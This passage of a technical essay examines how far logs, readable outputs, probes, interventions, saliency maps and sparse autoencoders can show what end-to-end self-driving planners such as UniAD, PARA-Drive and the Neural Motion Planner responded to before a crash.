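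PilotNet gave early evidence of this. Bojarski and colleagues displayed the values its first two layers produced for an image of an unpaved road. The outline of the road was clearly visible, although they had never trained the network to detect road outlines. The same layers showed mostly noise for an image of a forest with no road.

A follow-up, *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers a Car* (Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues, 2017), tested which parts of an image affected the steering. It combined the values from successive layers into a map of the regions where the network responded most strongly. The map highlighted lane markings, road edges and other cars. It also highlighted a partly hidden construction vehicle of a kind the developers believed was absent from the training data.

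To check the map, they shifted the highlighted regions sideways in 200 images and left the background in place. The steering changed nearly as much as when they shifted the whole image, and much more than when they shifted only the background. This is fairly strong evidence that the highlighted regions affected the steering, but it doesn't show what the network identified them as. If such a map had highlighted the person with the box, the network might still have responded as it would to a harmless drifting bag.

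In a more specific test, Gagvani and colleagues used an image editor to turn a green traffic light red, keeping the car's past motion and route instruction the same. The planner's chosen path changed from driving forward to a full stop. Since the image could affect the path only through the 384-number vector, some combination of those numbers must have carried the difference. The researchers acknowledge that the editor may have altered other details too, so the test doesn't prove that the vector represented the light's colour.

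They also recovered the route instruction from the vector with 98.3% accuracy, using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses a vector as a small number of active features. The route instruction was one of the values the vector started with, so this result is less impressive than it sounds.

### Slowing down without a moment of decision

Suppose a car slows from 50 to 30 km/h over four seconds as it approaches a woman standing at the kerb. A network that plans ten times a second produces about forty paths in that time, each a little slower than the last. No log entry marks the point where "proceed" became "yield". PilotNet's steering output was similarly gradual, because it was the inverse of the turning radius, which passes smoothly through zero between left and right turns.

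An investigator could say that the car began to yield when its deceleration passed 1 m/s², but she would have chosen that threshold herself rather than taken it from the software. There was no intermediate decision to yield, as defined above.

A modular car could slow down just as gradually. Its prediction module might put the probability that the woman will step out at 0.3, then 0.4, then 0.5, and its planner might reduce speed in proportion. It wouldn't have made a settled decision to yield either, but that matters less for an audit than being able to name what the logged values represent. The modular car's log would identify the event that the planner was responding to, and an investigator could compare the probabilities with the woman's movements on video. The fused car's log of paths would show the investigator when the car slowed but not what it slowed for.

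### Choosing between scored paths

Some end-to-end planners produce a record of their choice in the course of making it. Chen and colleagues describe designs that generate many possible paths, score each one and select the path with the best score. Gagvani and colleagues' planner produces 50 paths, each covering the next five seconds. It gives each path a single score, which is its predicted average distance in metres from the path a human driver would take, and selects the path with the lowest score.

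The choice of path is definite and can be identified, and the car relies on it when it follows the path. The scores are also an accurate record of how the software chose the path, because it chooses by comparing them. Logging 50 paths with 20 points each takes about 4 kilobytes at two bytes per coordinate, and the scores add only 100 bytes.

With this log, an investigator could learn more about why the car did not stop for the person on the dark road. If none of the 50 paths stopped in time, the part that generates paths needs repair. If a stopping path was available but scored 1.4 while driving straight on scored 0.9, where lower is better, the scoring was at fault. However, both parts work from the same 384 numbers, so a failure to register the person could have caused either result, and the log would not show whether it had.

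The gap between the two lowest scores, which the researchers call the score margin, does not reliably show how close the planner came to a different decision, because the two best paths may both run straight on, a few centimetres apart. The gap in score between the chosen path and the best stopping path would be more useful. The scores are also an unreliable measure of path quality. When the researchers ranked the 50 paths by their true distance from the human driver's, the planner's choice came 16.7th on average.

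A single score also can't show why a path was rejected. GTRS, one of the models that Motzkus and Bernhard studied, gives each path separate scores for criteria such as avoiding collisions, staying on the drivable area, obeying traffic lights and making progress. A log of these scores could show that the stopping path was rejected because it made too little progress.

The names of the scores can be misleading. The traffic-light score is at its maximum when there is no traffic light, so a perfect score doesn't mean the network detected a green light. Motzkus and Bernhard also found that features responding to a car ahead influence this score, probably because cars often queue at lights. They suggest that future models score violations instead, so that a high score would mean the network had detected evidence of a violation.

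## Readable outputs built into the network

Developers can train a driving network to output a path along with named values, such as a list of nearby objects. A log of these values looks much like a modular car's log. How much investigators can prove about a crash from this log depends on whether the planner received the values.

### Three places for a readable output

Write *x* for the sensor data, *z* for the latent vector, *r* for the readable values and *a* for the planned path. At a bottleneck, the network computes the readable values from the sensor data, and the planner receives nothing else:

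r = q(x)

a = g(r)

If the car hits a pedestrian and the log for the preceding seconds contains "no pedestrian", perception was at fault, because it gave the planner no label for her. The investigator still needs to check the rest of *r*, since she may appear there as an "unknown object" that the planner should have braked for. An engineer can also give the planner a corrected *r* and see whether it brakes, as in the modular car.

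With a side output, the network computes the readable values and the path separately from the same latent vector:

z = f(x)

r = q(z)

a = g(z)

Since *r* doesn't appear in the last line, changing it can't change the path. A logged "no pedestrian" now proves only that *q*, the part of the network that produces the readable values, didn't output the pedestrian's presence. *z* may have contained no evidence of her, or clear evidence that the planner handled badly. A logged "pedestrian" would be just as weak, because it wouldn't show that the planner had responded to her.

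In a mixed design, the planner receives both the readable values and the latent vector:

a = g(r, z)

"No pedestrian" proves here that the planner received a wrong value, but not that this value caused the crash. The planner may have relied mainly on *z*, which may also have carried evidence of the pedestrian. To find out, an engineer has to change *r* alone and see whether the path changes.

Side outputs do affect the car's driving in one way, through training. Developers usually add the two errors together,

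L = L_path + λ L_readable

where λ sets how much the readable values count. Both errors adjust the weights of *f*. A network that has practised listing pedestrians therefore probably has more information about pedestrians in *z*, even if the planner never receives the list. But that happened before the car left the factory, and it doesn't tell an investigator what the planner responded to on the night of the crash.

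### The Neural Motion Planner

The year after the Tempe crash, researchers from the same Uber group and the University of Toronto published a planner designed to be interpretable. The network in *End-to-end Interpretable Neural Motion Planner* (Zeng, Luo and colleagues, 2019) takes in a detailed map and ten lidar sweeps covering about a second. It computes a shared set of latent features from these inputs, then splits into two branches.

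One branch outputs boxes around other vehicles and forecasts where they will be over the next three seconds. The other outputs a cost for every spot around the car at seven moments over the same period, with a high cost for a bad place to be. The software then generates many paths that the car could physically follow, adds up the costs along each one and picks the cheapest:

s* = argmin Σₜ cₜ(sₜ)

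Here sₜ is the car's position at moment *t*, and cₜ is the cost map for that moment. The sum doesn't include the boxes, so the chosen path doesn't depend on them while the car is driving. This makes them side outputs, although Zeng and colleagues call them intermediate representations.

These outputs would also not show whether the network had detected the pedestrian. The researchers had labels only for vehicles, so the branch could not have reported a pedestrian, however clearly she appeared in the lidar data. An investigator has to know which categories a network can output before drawing conclusions from a missing detection.

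The cost map is the better record, because the software uses it to choose the path. If the spot where the woman stood had a low cost, the network had not marked it as a place to avoid. If the cost was high and the car drove there anyway, perhaps none of the available paths avoided her. Like a single path score, though, the map doesn't show why a cost is high or low. At 704 by 400 spots, seven moments and two bytes per number, the map for each plan would also take up about 3.9 megabytes, so a manufacturer might prefer to store only the costs along the paths that the software compared.

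Training the vehicle detector alongside the planner made little difference to collisions. Without it, 1.42% of planned paths hit another vehicle within three seconds, compared with 1.40% with it. The rate fell to 0.78% only when training also penalised paths that broke traffic rules or hit other vehicles. The readable output did no harm, and detection was about as accurate as in a network that didn't plan, but these results give a developer little reason to include it to improve driving.

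### UniAD

Hu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving*, made a much stronger case that readable tasks improve planning. Their network, UniAD, connects the tasks to one another instead of hanging them side by side, and a survey, *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), calls it a conceptual turning point for the field. It works in six steps:

1. An image network turns the camera views into a grid seen from above, with 200 by 200 cells and 256 numbers per cell.
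2. The tracking module searches the grid for objects and gives each one its own vector of 256 numbers, from which it computes a class and a box. It ignores a new object if the class score is below 0.4.
3. The mapping module does much the same for lanes, dividers, crossings and drivable road.
4. The motion module takes the vectors for objects and map elements and forecasts six possible paths for each object.
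5. The occupancy module marks the cells that each tracked object will fill over the next two seconds.
6. The planner combines a vector for the car itself with the navigation command, gathers more information from the grid and outputs a three-second path. A fixed formula then moves this path away from occupied cells.

Most of what the modules pass to each other is latent. The readable value that reaches the final path is the occupancy map, through the formula in the last step. Write τ̂ for the planner's path and τ for the adjusted one. The software looks for the τ that minimises

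‖τ − τ̂‖² + 5 Σₜ D(τₜ, Oₜ)

where Oₜ is the occupancy map at moment *t* and *D* grows as the path gets closer to occupied cells. The first term keeps the car near the original path. UniAD is therefore a mixed design.

If the tracking module misses a car, the car won't appear in the occupancy map, which contains only tracked objects. The log is therefore enough to prove that the formula couldn't have moved the path away from the car. But the planner also uses the grid from the first step, which may still contain evidence of the car.

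In one scene that Hu and colleagues present, the tracking module missed a stationary car in two consecutive frames and a fast-approaching one in the earlier frame, but the planner still gave a lot of weight to the grid cells where both cars were. Hu and colleagues take this as a sign of robustness, and for driving it probably is. For an investigator, though, the object list can omit something the planner was responding to. Hu and colleagues had criticised the Neural Motion Planner because its two branches risked producing inconsistent results. Their own design reduces that risk but doesn't remove it.

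Researchers trained versions of the network with some tasks missing to measure what each task contributed. Distance is the average gap between the planned path and the one a human driver took.

| Version | Distance | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Planning only | 1.13 m | 0.77% |
| All tasks, in separate branches | 1.15 m | 0.94% |
| Connected tasks, without occupancy | 1.01 m | 0.72% |
| Connected tasks, with occupancy | 1.00 m | 0.43% |

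Connecting all the tasks cut collisions by 44% compared with planning alone, while putting them in separate branches made planning slightly worse. If these results held generally, developers would have a good reason to feed readable outputs into the planner, which would also help auditors.

The evidence is less reliable than the table suggests. All these tests are open-loop, meaning the researchers compared planned paths with recordings and the network never drove a car. The collision rates also leave out pedestrians. When NVIDIA researchers later rescored UniAD with pedestrians included, its collision rate rose from 0.08% to 0.40%.

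### PARA-Drive

That rescoring comes from *PARA-Drive* (Weng, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2024), which examined UniAD connection by connection. It found that removing the occupancy formula lowered the planner's average collision rate from 0.40% to 0.16% under its own scoring, because the formula tended to produce zigzag paths near groups of objects. Hu and colleagues had found that the formula reduced collisions, but the two teams scored collisions differently, which may explain some of the disagreement. Dropping the formula also removed the one readable value that had directly shaped the final path.

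PARA-Drive keeps the top-down grid and connects four modules to it in parallel: mapping, tracking with motion prediction, occupancy, and planning. None passes anything to another. In the notation above, the grid is *z*, the planner computes g(z), and the other three modules produce side outputs.

Because the planner doesn't wait for the other modules, the car can switch them off while driving without changing the planned path. The network runs 2.77 times as fast as UniAD, so it can update the path more often. Weng and colleagues suggest turning the readable modules on, or running them at a lower frame rate, when someone needs them for interpretation, safety checks or the passenger's display.

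An investigator could then find no readable values for the moment of a crash, or only values from half a second earlier. Even if the modules were running, the log would show their outputs but not what the planner used.

Leaving the modules out of training, however, made planning worse. With all the tasks in training, the average collision rate was 0.20%, and 0.32% of planned paths left the road. Without occupancy prediction, the rates rose to 0.64% and 4.19%, and without motion prediction, to 0.60% and 4.05%. Leaving out mapping did not increase collisions, but the rate at which paths strayed from the human driver's lane rose from 1.20% to 3.03%. The readable tasks seem to have improved the grid during training, and the benefit remained after the car stopped computing their outputs.

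This is hard to reconcile with Hu and colleagues' finding that separate branches were worse than planning alone. Weng and colleagues think that training driving and perception together needn't make the tasks interfere with each other, and their perception modules performed about as well as UniAD's. If they are right, a developer can choose the placement that leaves the weakest record and still get the better driving and higher speed. That would make auditors' work harder, though these tests were also open-loop.

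### Waymo's structured representations

Among commercial systems described in 2025, Waymo's is the clearest example of a mixed design. An encoder combines camera, lidar and radar data and produces both learned vectors, which Waymo calls embeddings, and "materialized structured representations", such as objects, their attributes and the layout of the road. "Materialized" means that the software computes these as separate values instead of leaving them implicit in the vectors. A vision-language model built with Google's Gemini adds information about unusual scenes. A decoder uses all of this to generate the car's path and forecasts for other road users.

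Waymo gives three reasons for keeping the structured values even though the embeddings carry richer information. The car can use them to check its plans for correctness and safety while it is driving. Engineers can simulate traffic with less computation by moving objects around a road layout instead of generating every camera pixel. The values also provide clear signals for grading the car's behaviour in evaluation and reinforcement learning.

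Because these values are used for checks during a drive, the car has to compute them as it drives, whereas PARA-Drive's outputs are optional. The network in the car is a smaller copy of the one Waymo trains in its data centres, but Waymo says it mirrors the larger model's structure. A Waymo log could therefore contain an object list for every moment before a crash. Even if the planner had not used the list, the separate checking software might have acted on it.

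Waymo's Dolgov also told Understanding AI that a single large model makes it easy to get started but is nowhere near adequate for full autonomy at scale. One problem is proving that the car is safe. Waymo's engineers can test each component separately, as in a modular pipeline. For example, they can check the encoder's object list against the known contents of a scene.

This is a good argument for testing perception, but it doesn't cover everything the decoder receives. An encoder could list every object correctly and still pass on embeddings that cause the decoder to make mistakes. In Waymo's example of a vehicle on fire, the vision-language model can prompt the car to turn around even if the lanes are clear and every object is correctly placed, so the object list alone wouldn't explain the turn.

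If a Waymo car hit a pedestrian after logging "no pedestrian", an investigator could conclude that the encoder had made an error, but not that the decoder lacked any information about her, because the decoder also receives embeddings. Waymo's description doesn't show how heavily the decoder relies on the objects compared with the embeddings.

### Tesla's outputs on request

Tesla makes the opposite choice, and not only for simplicity. According to Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*, Ashok Elluswamy's examples include deciding whether to go around a puddle by briefly entering an empty oncoming lane, and judging whether an animal means to cross. These cases are hard for hand-written rules and object lists in the same way as the ball rolling into the road.

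Elluswamy argued at a computer vision workshop in Honolulu in October 2025 that Tesla can still get readable results out of the network. In a summary of the talk, the Tesla commentator Sawyer Merritt wrote that the company can prompt the model to output three-dimensional occupancy, road boundaries, objects, signs and traffic lights. It can also ask the model in ordinary language why it made a decision, which raises separate problems about whether the answer is faithful.

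According to Merritt's summary, these outputs "don't drive the car". If that is right, they are side outputs. It's less clear whether a customer's car computes them on every drive. The word "prompt" suggests that engineers request them when they want them, which would leave nothing to log on an ordinary drive, but the car may also compute some of them all the time. Merritt's wording is a second-hand paraphrase, so it would be unwise to rest a legal argument on it.

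On-request outputs can still help an engineer fix a fault. If Tesla has stored the camera video and the software version, the engineer can run the network again and request a list of objects. If the list includes the pedestrian, the latent features contained enough information to detect her, and the engineer has some reason to examine the planning side. If the pedestrian is missing, the engineer learns less, because the fault may be in the part of the network that produces the list.

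Investigators have more reason to be cautious about an object list produced after the crash, because the car may never have computed it. If Tesla has retrained the part of the network that produces the list since the crash, the new list may include a pedestrian whom the old version would have missed. The manufacturer also chooses which outputs to request from the model and how, so an outsider would need access to the same model to check them.

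### What readable outputs cost

People have to label the correct readable outputs for training. Planned paths don't need labeling, because a recording of a human driver already contains the path. For the Neural Motion Planner, Zeng and colleagues used a dataset of about 1.4 million frames, with boxes drawn around vehicles every tenth of a second. Adding pedestrians, cyclists or people carrying boxes would require more labels, and a manufacturer would have to choose the categories before knowing which ones a future investigation would need.

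Some researchers think that most of this expense is avoidable. *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) describes a design that doesn't need hand-drawn three-dimensional labels. The paper reports that the design has a collision rate of 0.43% at three seconds, compared with 0.71% for UniAD, and runs 3.4 times as fast. These collision rates come from the kind of scoring that Weng and colleagues later criticised, so the exact gap may not mean much. But even a smaller improvement would give developers reason to question paying for the labels.

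Readable outputs also add computation in the car. On a data-centre graphics chip, UniAD's image network and object detector processed 4.2 frames a second. Adding tracking, mapping, motion, occupancy and planning reduced the rate to 1.8, at which a car travelling at 50 km/h covers nearly eight metres between plans. Tracking accounted for more than half of the slowdown. The full network did only 29% more arithmetic than the detector, so a faster implementation might recover some of the lost speed. PARA-Drive avoids the slowdown by not computing the readable outputs.

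The most serious drawback applies only to bottlenecks, which discard information the planner could have used. Weng and colleagues measured this by cutting the planner off from the grid and giving it the output of one module at a time. They tried each output both in readable form, such as boxes, and as the latent vectors from which the module computes that form.

| What the planner received | Collision rate, readable form | Collision rate, latent form |
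|---|---|---|
| Objects and their motion | 0.97% | 0.14% |
| Map | 1.22% | 0.20% |
| Occupancy | 1.85% | 0.38% |

The collision rate was 0.13% with the whole grid and 5.88% with only a navigation command. A planner given only the boxes thus avoided most of the collisions of a planner with no view of the road, but it collided about seven times as often as one given the latent vectors from the same module.

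The comparison is a little unfair to readable values. A sensible bottleneck would pass objects, map and occupancy together, along with traffic lights and anything else engineers thought important, but Weng and colleagues didn't test that combination. It would probably narrow the gap but probably wouldn't close it, because a scene has many details that no one thinks to name.

### Leakage

When a bottleneck would discard useful information, training pushes the network to pass that information through anyway. Researchers have studied this in concept bottleneck models, which first predict a set of human-chosen concepts and then compute their answer from those predictions alone. A driving version might output one number each for "pedestrian ahead", "red light" and "lane blocked", then choose a speed from those three numbers. Leakage occurs when a number carries information beyond the concept it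 is named after.

Suppose the bottleneck contains a single number *p*, the probability that a pedestrian is ahead, and the developers train the whole network on the sum of a driving loss and a labelling loss. On an empty road, the labelling loss is −ln(1 − *p*), which is close to zero when *p* is. The car should brake slightly earlier on wet roads, but the bottleneck has no concept for wetness.

The network can output *p* = 0.01 on a dry, empty road and *p* = 0.02 on a wet, empty one. This raises the labelling loss on the wet road from about 0.010 to 0.020. The planner can then compute braking, on a scale from 0 to 1, as

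a = 10 × (p − 0.01), with a maximum of 1

The car doesn't brake on the dry road, brakes at 0.1 on the wet road, and brakes fully when *p* = 0.99 for a pedestrian. If braking on wet roads lowers the driving loss by more than 0.01, training favours this arrangement over one with accurate readable outputs.

A log that rounds *p* to a label would record "no pedestrian" for both empty roads. These entries are correct and would pass a test of the labels, but they can't explain why the car braked on one of the roads. An investigator who had the exact value of 0.02 might wrongly conclude that the software had found weak evidence of a pedestrian. The bottleneck is intact, since everything the planner received passed through *p*, but the value no longer has its agreed meaning.

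Bottlenecks in real driving networks can carry far more hidden information than a single probability can. The second decimal place of a bounding box's position could carry a signal about the weather, and an occupancy map of 200 by 200 cells contains 40,000 numbers that could carry similar signals.

Developers can reduce leakage by training the concept predictor separately, so that driving errors never adjust it, but this doesn't eliminate leakage. A pedestrian detector may become less certain in rain even though no one trained it to detect rain, and a planner trained on its probabilities can learn to use that drop in certainty.

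Passing yes-or-no values instead of probabilities leaves less room for hidden information. Ten such values still allow 1,024 combinations, though, and a network could use a concept that rarely matters to carry unrelated information. The planner would also lose the distinction between 51% and 99% confidence in a detection, which matters for careful driving.

UniAD's occupancy formula avoids one cause of leakage. Engineers wrote the formula by hand and applied it only after training, to a map that marks each cell as occupied or free. Driving errors therefore never passed back through the formula, so the network had no opportunity to learn to encode extra information in the map for it. If a trained planner reads the values instead, the manufacturer should at least log them exactly as the planner received them, because rounding them to labels erases any sign of a leak.

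## Whether a recorded result was used in the decision

Suppose the maker of the second car in the opening example had stored its latent vectors along with the video and the path. Months after the crash, an engineer works out how to read them and gets "person" for the final second. The software evidently had some information about the person with the box. But the engineer still doesn't know whether the planned path depended on that information, and she can't find out by reading the vector more accurately.

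### Present, readable and used

Information about a person is present in a latent vector if the vector differs consistently between scenes with a person and scenes without one. It is readable if someone has found a calculation that recovers it and has checked the calculation on new scenes. The planner uses it if changing that information in the vector would have changed the path.

Engineers usually test for readable information by probing. They run the finished network on many scenes, store the latent vector *z* from each one and label the scenes "person" or "no person". They then train a small reader, called a probe, to predict the label from the vector. Many probes are just a weighted sum,

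p = w · z + b

where training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*. The driving network's own weights stay fixed. If a simple probe works on new scenes, the information was present in the vector and is readable.

A failed probe is weaker evidence than a successful one, because a more complex probe might have succeeded. But success with a very complex probe is also hard to interpret. The person is visible in the raw camera image, so a large enough probe could detect them from the image alone, without using anything the driving network computed.

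Probes can also succeed by recognising the street, since moments from the same drive look alike. Motzkus and Bernhard trained probes to recover a car's speed, acceleration and driving command. To guard against this problem, they tested the probes on drives kept out of training and gave lower scores to representations that made the scenario easy to identify.

Even a perfect probe can't establish that the planner used the value it recovers. In the rotated two-number network from the earlier example, a probe with weights (0.71, 0.71) recovers the "person" value exactly. But if the planner's weights are (−0.71, 0.71), the planner responds only to the wet road.

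| Scene | Latent vector | Probe for "person" | Braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person, dry road | (0.42, 0.71) | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| No person, wet road | (−0.42, 0.71) | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Person, wet road | (0, 1.13) | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| No person, dry road | (0, 0.28) | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The probe is right every time, but the person has no effect on braking. An engineer can discover this through an intervention, which means changing one thing, holding the rest fixed and checking whether the plan changes. In the first scene, subtracting (0.42, 0.42) from the vector lowers the "person" value from 0.8 to 0.2 and leaves the wet-road value unchanged. Braking stays at 0.2, so the planner wasn't using the "person" value.

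An investigator testing whether the plan depended on the logged label "pedestrian" must change the label alone. If she erases the pedestrian from the image and the car no longer brakes, the plan depended on the pedestrian's image, but it may not have depended on the label, because the erasure also changed everything else the network computed from those pixels. If the label is a side output, changing it can never affect the path, so she has to change the part of the latent vector from which the network computed it.

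Probing is least informative when the image network was trained separately from the planner. Gagvani and colleagues built their planner on a ready-made image network and kept that network's weights fixed while training the planner. A probe on the network's grid of patches would probably detect pedestrians, signs and much else, whether or not the planner had learned to respond to any of them.

### Misleading cues in imitation learning

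A network that learns by imitating people can easily learn to rely on the wrong information, because training favours any cue that predicts what the human driver did, even if the driver was responding to something else. For example, if drivers often slowed beside a certain building because of the crossing in front of it, the network could learn to slow for the building.

The car's own recent motion is an especially easy cue for a network to rely on. Suppose a driver presses and releases the brake 60 times in an hour, and the recording contains ten decisions a second, or 36,000 in all. A network that repeats the previous braking decision is wrong only the 120 times the driver presses or releases the brake. It is right 99.7% of the time, but it would never begin to brake if it were driving the car.

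Researchers call the general problem causal confusion and this version of it the copycat problem. *Exploring the Causality of End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) credits the pioneering remedy to *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019). De Haan and colleagues trained a driving policy that could work under different assumptions about which inputs matter, then used interventions to find the right assumption.

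Two papers cited by Gagvani and colleagues, including *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2024), showed that planners can score well in standard open-loop tests using only the car's past motion. A good open-loop score is therefore weak evidence that a planner uses its cameras.

More recent planners do seem to depend on their camera input. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) blanked the camera input of four driving models in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, and the planned paths moved by 2.4 to 3.3 metres on average. A blank image is unlike anything in the models' training, so some of that movement may be a reaction to unfamiliar input. Still, if a planner only copied its past motion, its path wouldn't have changed.

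### Changing what the planner receives

In a mixed design, a logged "pedestrian" may have reached the planner without affecting the path it chose. Li and colleagues at Baidu tested this with a planner that receives a top-down grid of latent features computed from cameras and lidar, along with readable values such as a list of obstacles, the state of the traffic lights and the car's speed. The readable values came from the CARLA driving simulator, so they were always correct.

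The researchers set one input at a time to zero and let the network drive. The driving score, out of 100, is the percentage of the route completed multiplied by a factor that falls with each collision or violation.

| Input set to zero | Driving score |
|---|---|
| None | 95.30 |
| Obstacle list | 94.86 |
| Stop signs | 94.91 |
| Previous speeds | 93.92 |
| Current speed | 88.61 |
| Top-down grid | 51.66 |
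| Traffic lights | 49.74 |
| Lane-level route | 20.64 |

A log from this car could contain both "obstacle ahead" and "red light", each correct and delivered to the planner. The driving score fell by roughly half without the traffic light information but hardly changed without the obstacle list. When the researchers changed a green light to red in the planner's input, the car braked before the stop line.

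Li and colleagues' conclusion that the obstacle list is insignificant for planning may go too far. The grid also contains information about obstacles, so the planner could have used either source and managed with whichever remained. The grid was probably the main source, because hiding parts of it led to more collisions even when the planner still had the obstacle list. The unaltered network's score also matches its result on 32 routes of only 70 metres each. If these were the test routes, they may have included few situations where the list would have helped.

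Another test shows that the result can depend heavily on the replacement value. Setting either the lane-level route or the target point to zero ruined the driving. Editing only one to indicate a different direction had little effect on where the car went, but editing both together could send it the wrong way down the road. An engineer who had tried only the single edits might have concluded that the planner used neither input.

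### Saliency maps

A saliency map colours the parts of an image that seem to matter most to the output, and people often use one first to find out what a network responded to. Many maps use gradients, which measure how much a tiny change in each part of the image would alter the path.

Li and colleagues made maps of this kind, which highlighted traffic lights, drivable lanes and vehicles at junctions. That is reassuring, but a tiny change is a poor stand-in for removing an object. Suppose braking is

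a = 2p, with a maximum of 1

where *p* is the evidence for a pedestrian. If *p* is 0.9, the car is already braking fully, and a slightly larger or smaller *p* makes no difference. The gradient is zero and the map leaves the pedestrian dark, although she is the only reason the car is braking.

Motzkus and Bernhard list other ways their relevance maps can mislead. An internal feature may respond to weather or lighting, which has no particular place in the image, or mainly to the car's speed, which isn't in the image at all. Some features respond to everything except a certain object, so the map highlights the area around the object instead of the object itself. In one of their models, the image network's design also produced high values near the centre of the image that could hide the real signal.

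The PilotNet map is more convincing than most because its developers also shifted the highlighted regions and measured the steering.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A probe can find only what someone thought to label. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It breaks a latent vector down into a small number of active features, which people then try to name. Engineers build one as follows:

1. They choose a point in the finished driving network, ideally one that everything must pass through on its way to the planned path, and record the latent vector *z* there for many scenes.
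2. An encoder multiplies *z* by a table of weights *E* to get a list of feature values.
3. The software keeps only the *k* largest values and sets the rest, and any negative ones, to zero. The result is *f*.
4. A decoder, *D*, holds one direction for each feature. It multiplies each direction by the feature's value and adds them up to rebuild the vector.
5. Training adjusts *E* and *D* to make the rebuilt vector as close as possible to the original.
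6. People look at the scenes where a feature is strongest and propose a name for it.

In symbols,

f = ReLU(TopK(Ez))

ẑ = Df

and training minimises ‖z − ẑ‖².

In the rotation example, an autoencoder might learn the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). It could then rebuild the vector (0.42, 0.71) as 0.8 of the first plus 0.2 of the second, which are the "person" and "wet road" values that the rotation had hidden. But it may not find these directions, because training favours whichever directions rebuild the vectors best with few active features, and these may not match anything people have a word for.

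The autoencoder that Gagvani and colleagues trained on their planner has 384 features, of which at most 24 can be active at once. A log of the active features would look a little like a modular system's log, with entries such as "feature 137: 0.6". Its usefulness would depend on whether people had named the features correctly and whether those features affected the driving.

### Active features and influential features

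Motzkus and Bernhard trained autoencoders on GTRS and iPad, two planners that score candidate paths. They read the vector just before the scoring stage. Each candidate path has its own vector there, so they could compare the features behind different paths in the same scene.

A feature's activation is how strong it is in a scene, and its attribution is how much it contributed to a path's score. In one scene where GTRS chose to drive straight on, a feature for yellow markings at left turns was among the most active, but it lowered the chosen path's score. A log that listed only active features would have put this feature near the top without showing that it counted against the decision.

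One test connected features with GTRS's separate scores by replacing promising features one at a time with their average values and measuring how much each score changed. It linked a car ahead to the traffic-light score through feature 58, one of a group of "car ahead" features that affected every score. An unusual traffic-light score in the log might therefore be the effect of a queue of cars.

The score does depend on the feature, since it changed when the researchers changed the feature. That dependence is a mistake in what the network learned, because a car ahead doesn't change the rule about stopping at a red light.

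These features also had a much stronger effect on the collision scores for candidate paths that would have run into the car ahead than for the chosen path. To find out why a planner rejected a safe path or failed to reject a dangerous one, an investigator would need the features for those paths as well. Motzkus and Bernhard measured influence using only the ten scenes where each feature was strongest, so the results may not hold in ordinary traffic.

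Researchers found that the planner in the iPad model apparently didn't use the rear camera at all. Removing the camera left the features unchanged, and the gradient from the output back to the camera was too small to measure. A manufacturer could therefore store a complete and accurate recording of the rear video from such a car, and nothing in it would have influenced the path. The researchers suspect the same is true of other models trained on the same dataset.

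Inserting an autoencoder into a planner can change how it drives. The GTRS autoencoder that Motzkus and Bernhard selected reproduced 99.5% of the variation in the latent vectors, but passing the rebuilt vectors to the scoring stage lowered the driving score from 0.524 to 0.496. With a larger autoencoder the score was 0.552, so the drop isn't inevitable, but in both cases the planner is not quite the same as the one that was on the road. The manufacturer could avoid this by computing the features only for the log and giving the planner the original vectors. The planner would then not use the logged features in its decision, and the log would lack whatever the autoencoder didn't reproduce.

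They also removed three features that had a large effect on several scores. The driving score rose to 0.593, mostly because the car stayed on the drivable area more reliably, while its progress score fell from 0.638 to 0.538. They chose these features for their influence on the scores and their correlation with one another, and they don't name the concept any of them represents. The experiment shows that the network uses these features, which a successful probe doesn't show, but it doesn't identify their meaning as a probe would.

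### From the image to the brakes

Gagvani and colleagues traced the same kind of features from the camera to the path. They first grouped features that tended to be active together, then used these groups to recover the route instruction, which was one of the network's inputs, with 98.3% accuracy. Most scenes were straight driving, and accuracy for right turns was 86.4%.

They then measured how much the camera image affected the features. They ran each of 9,000 images with three route instructions and two driving histories, one stationary and one at a steady 21 km/h, for a total of 54,000 runs. Because every image appeared with every combination of instruction and history, they could calculate how much of the variation in the features came from each input.

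The image alone accounted for 14.3%. Another 18.5% came from the image in combination with the other inputs; for example, a red light matters more when the car is moving. The remaining two-thirds came from the route instruction and the driving history. These shares depend on which inputs the researchers compared. They used the histories of a parked car and a moving car, which are very different, and more similar histories would have left a larger share for the image. The shares also describe the features, not the path, and the path may depend mostly on a few of those features.

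To test particular objects, one model proposed a change to each scene and an image editor made it. Among other changes, the editor turned 193 green lights red and added 145 pedestrians and 46 stop signs. Some edits failed in ways that matter for the conclusions. One added an oddly placed stop sign but also warped the scene and deleted several parked cars, so the missing cars could have caused a change in the path. Another edit added a clear stop sign, and the planned path became only slightly shorter.

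Gagvani and colleagues tested whether features that rise when a light turns red also make the car brake when raised directly. They raised one feature at a time, rebuilt the vector and ran the rest of the planner. For the features that responded most to edits that should make a car stop, braking changed in the expected direction in 61% of cases, compared with about 50% for guessing. The correlation between a feature's response to the edit and its effect on braking was 0.172, so one accounts for about 3% of the variation in the other. The alignment, which they describe as consistently positive but moderate, is too weak for an investigator to rely on.

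Ordinary driving data was a somewhat better guide to braking. The correlation between how closely a feature accompanied braking and how much braking it caused was 0.434. For path curvature, the correlation was negative.

Of the features the researchers tested, feature 137 had the strongest reliable effect on braking, and raising it made the car brake harder. They labelled its group "high-speed straight driving" because the group was most active in such scenes, where the car braked slightly less than average. Someone reading that label in a log would be unlikely to guess that raising the feature increases braking.

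The same planner also left useful information unused. The researchers trained a small add-on to correct the scores of the candidate paths, using the features, each path and its existing score. This reduced the average error of the chosen path by 3.44%. The features contained no new information, because the autoencoder computed them from a vector that the original scoring stage already had. An add-on that received the raw vector instead still reduced the error by 2.74%.

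### Removing one object at a time

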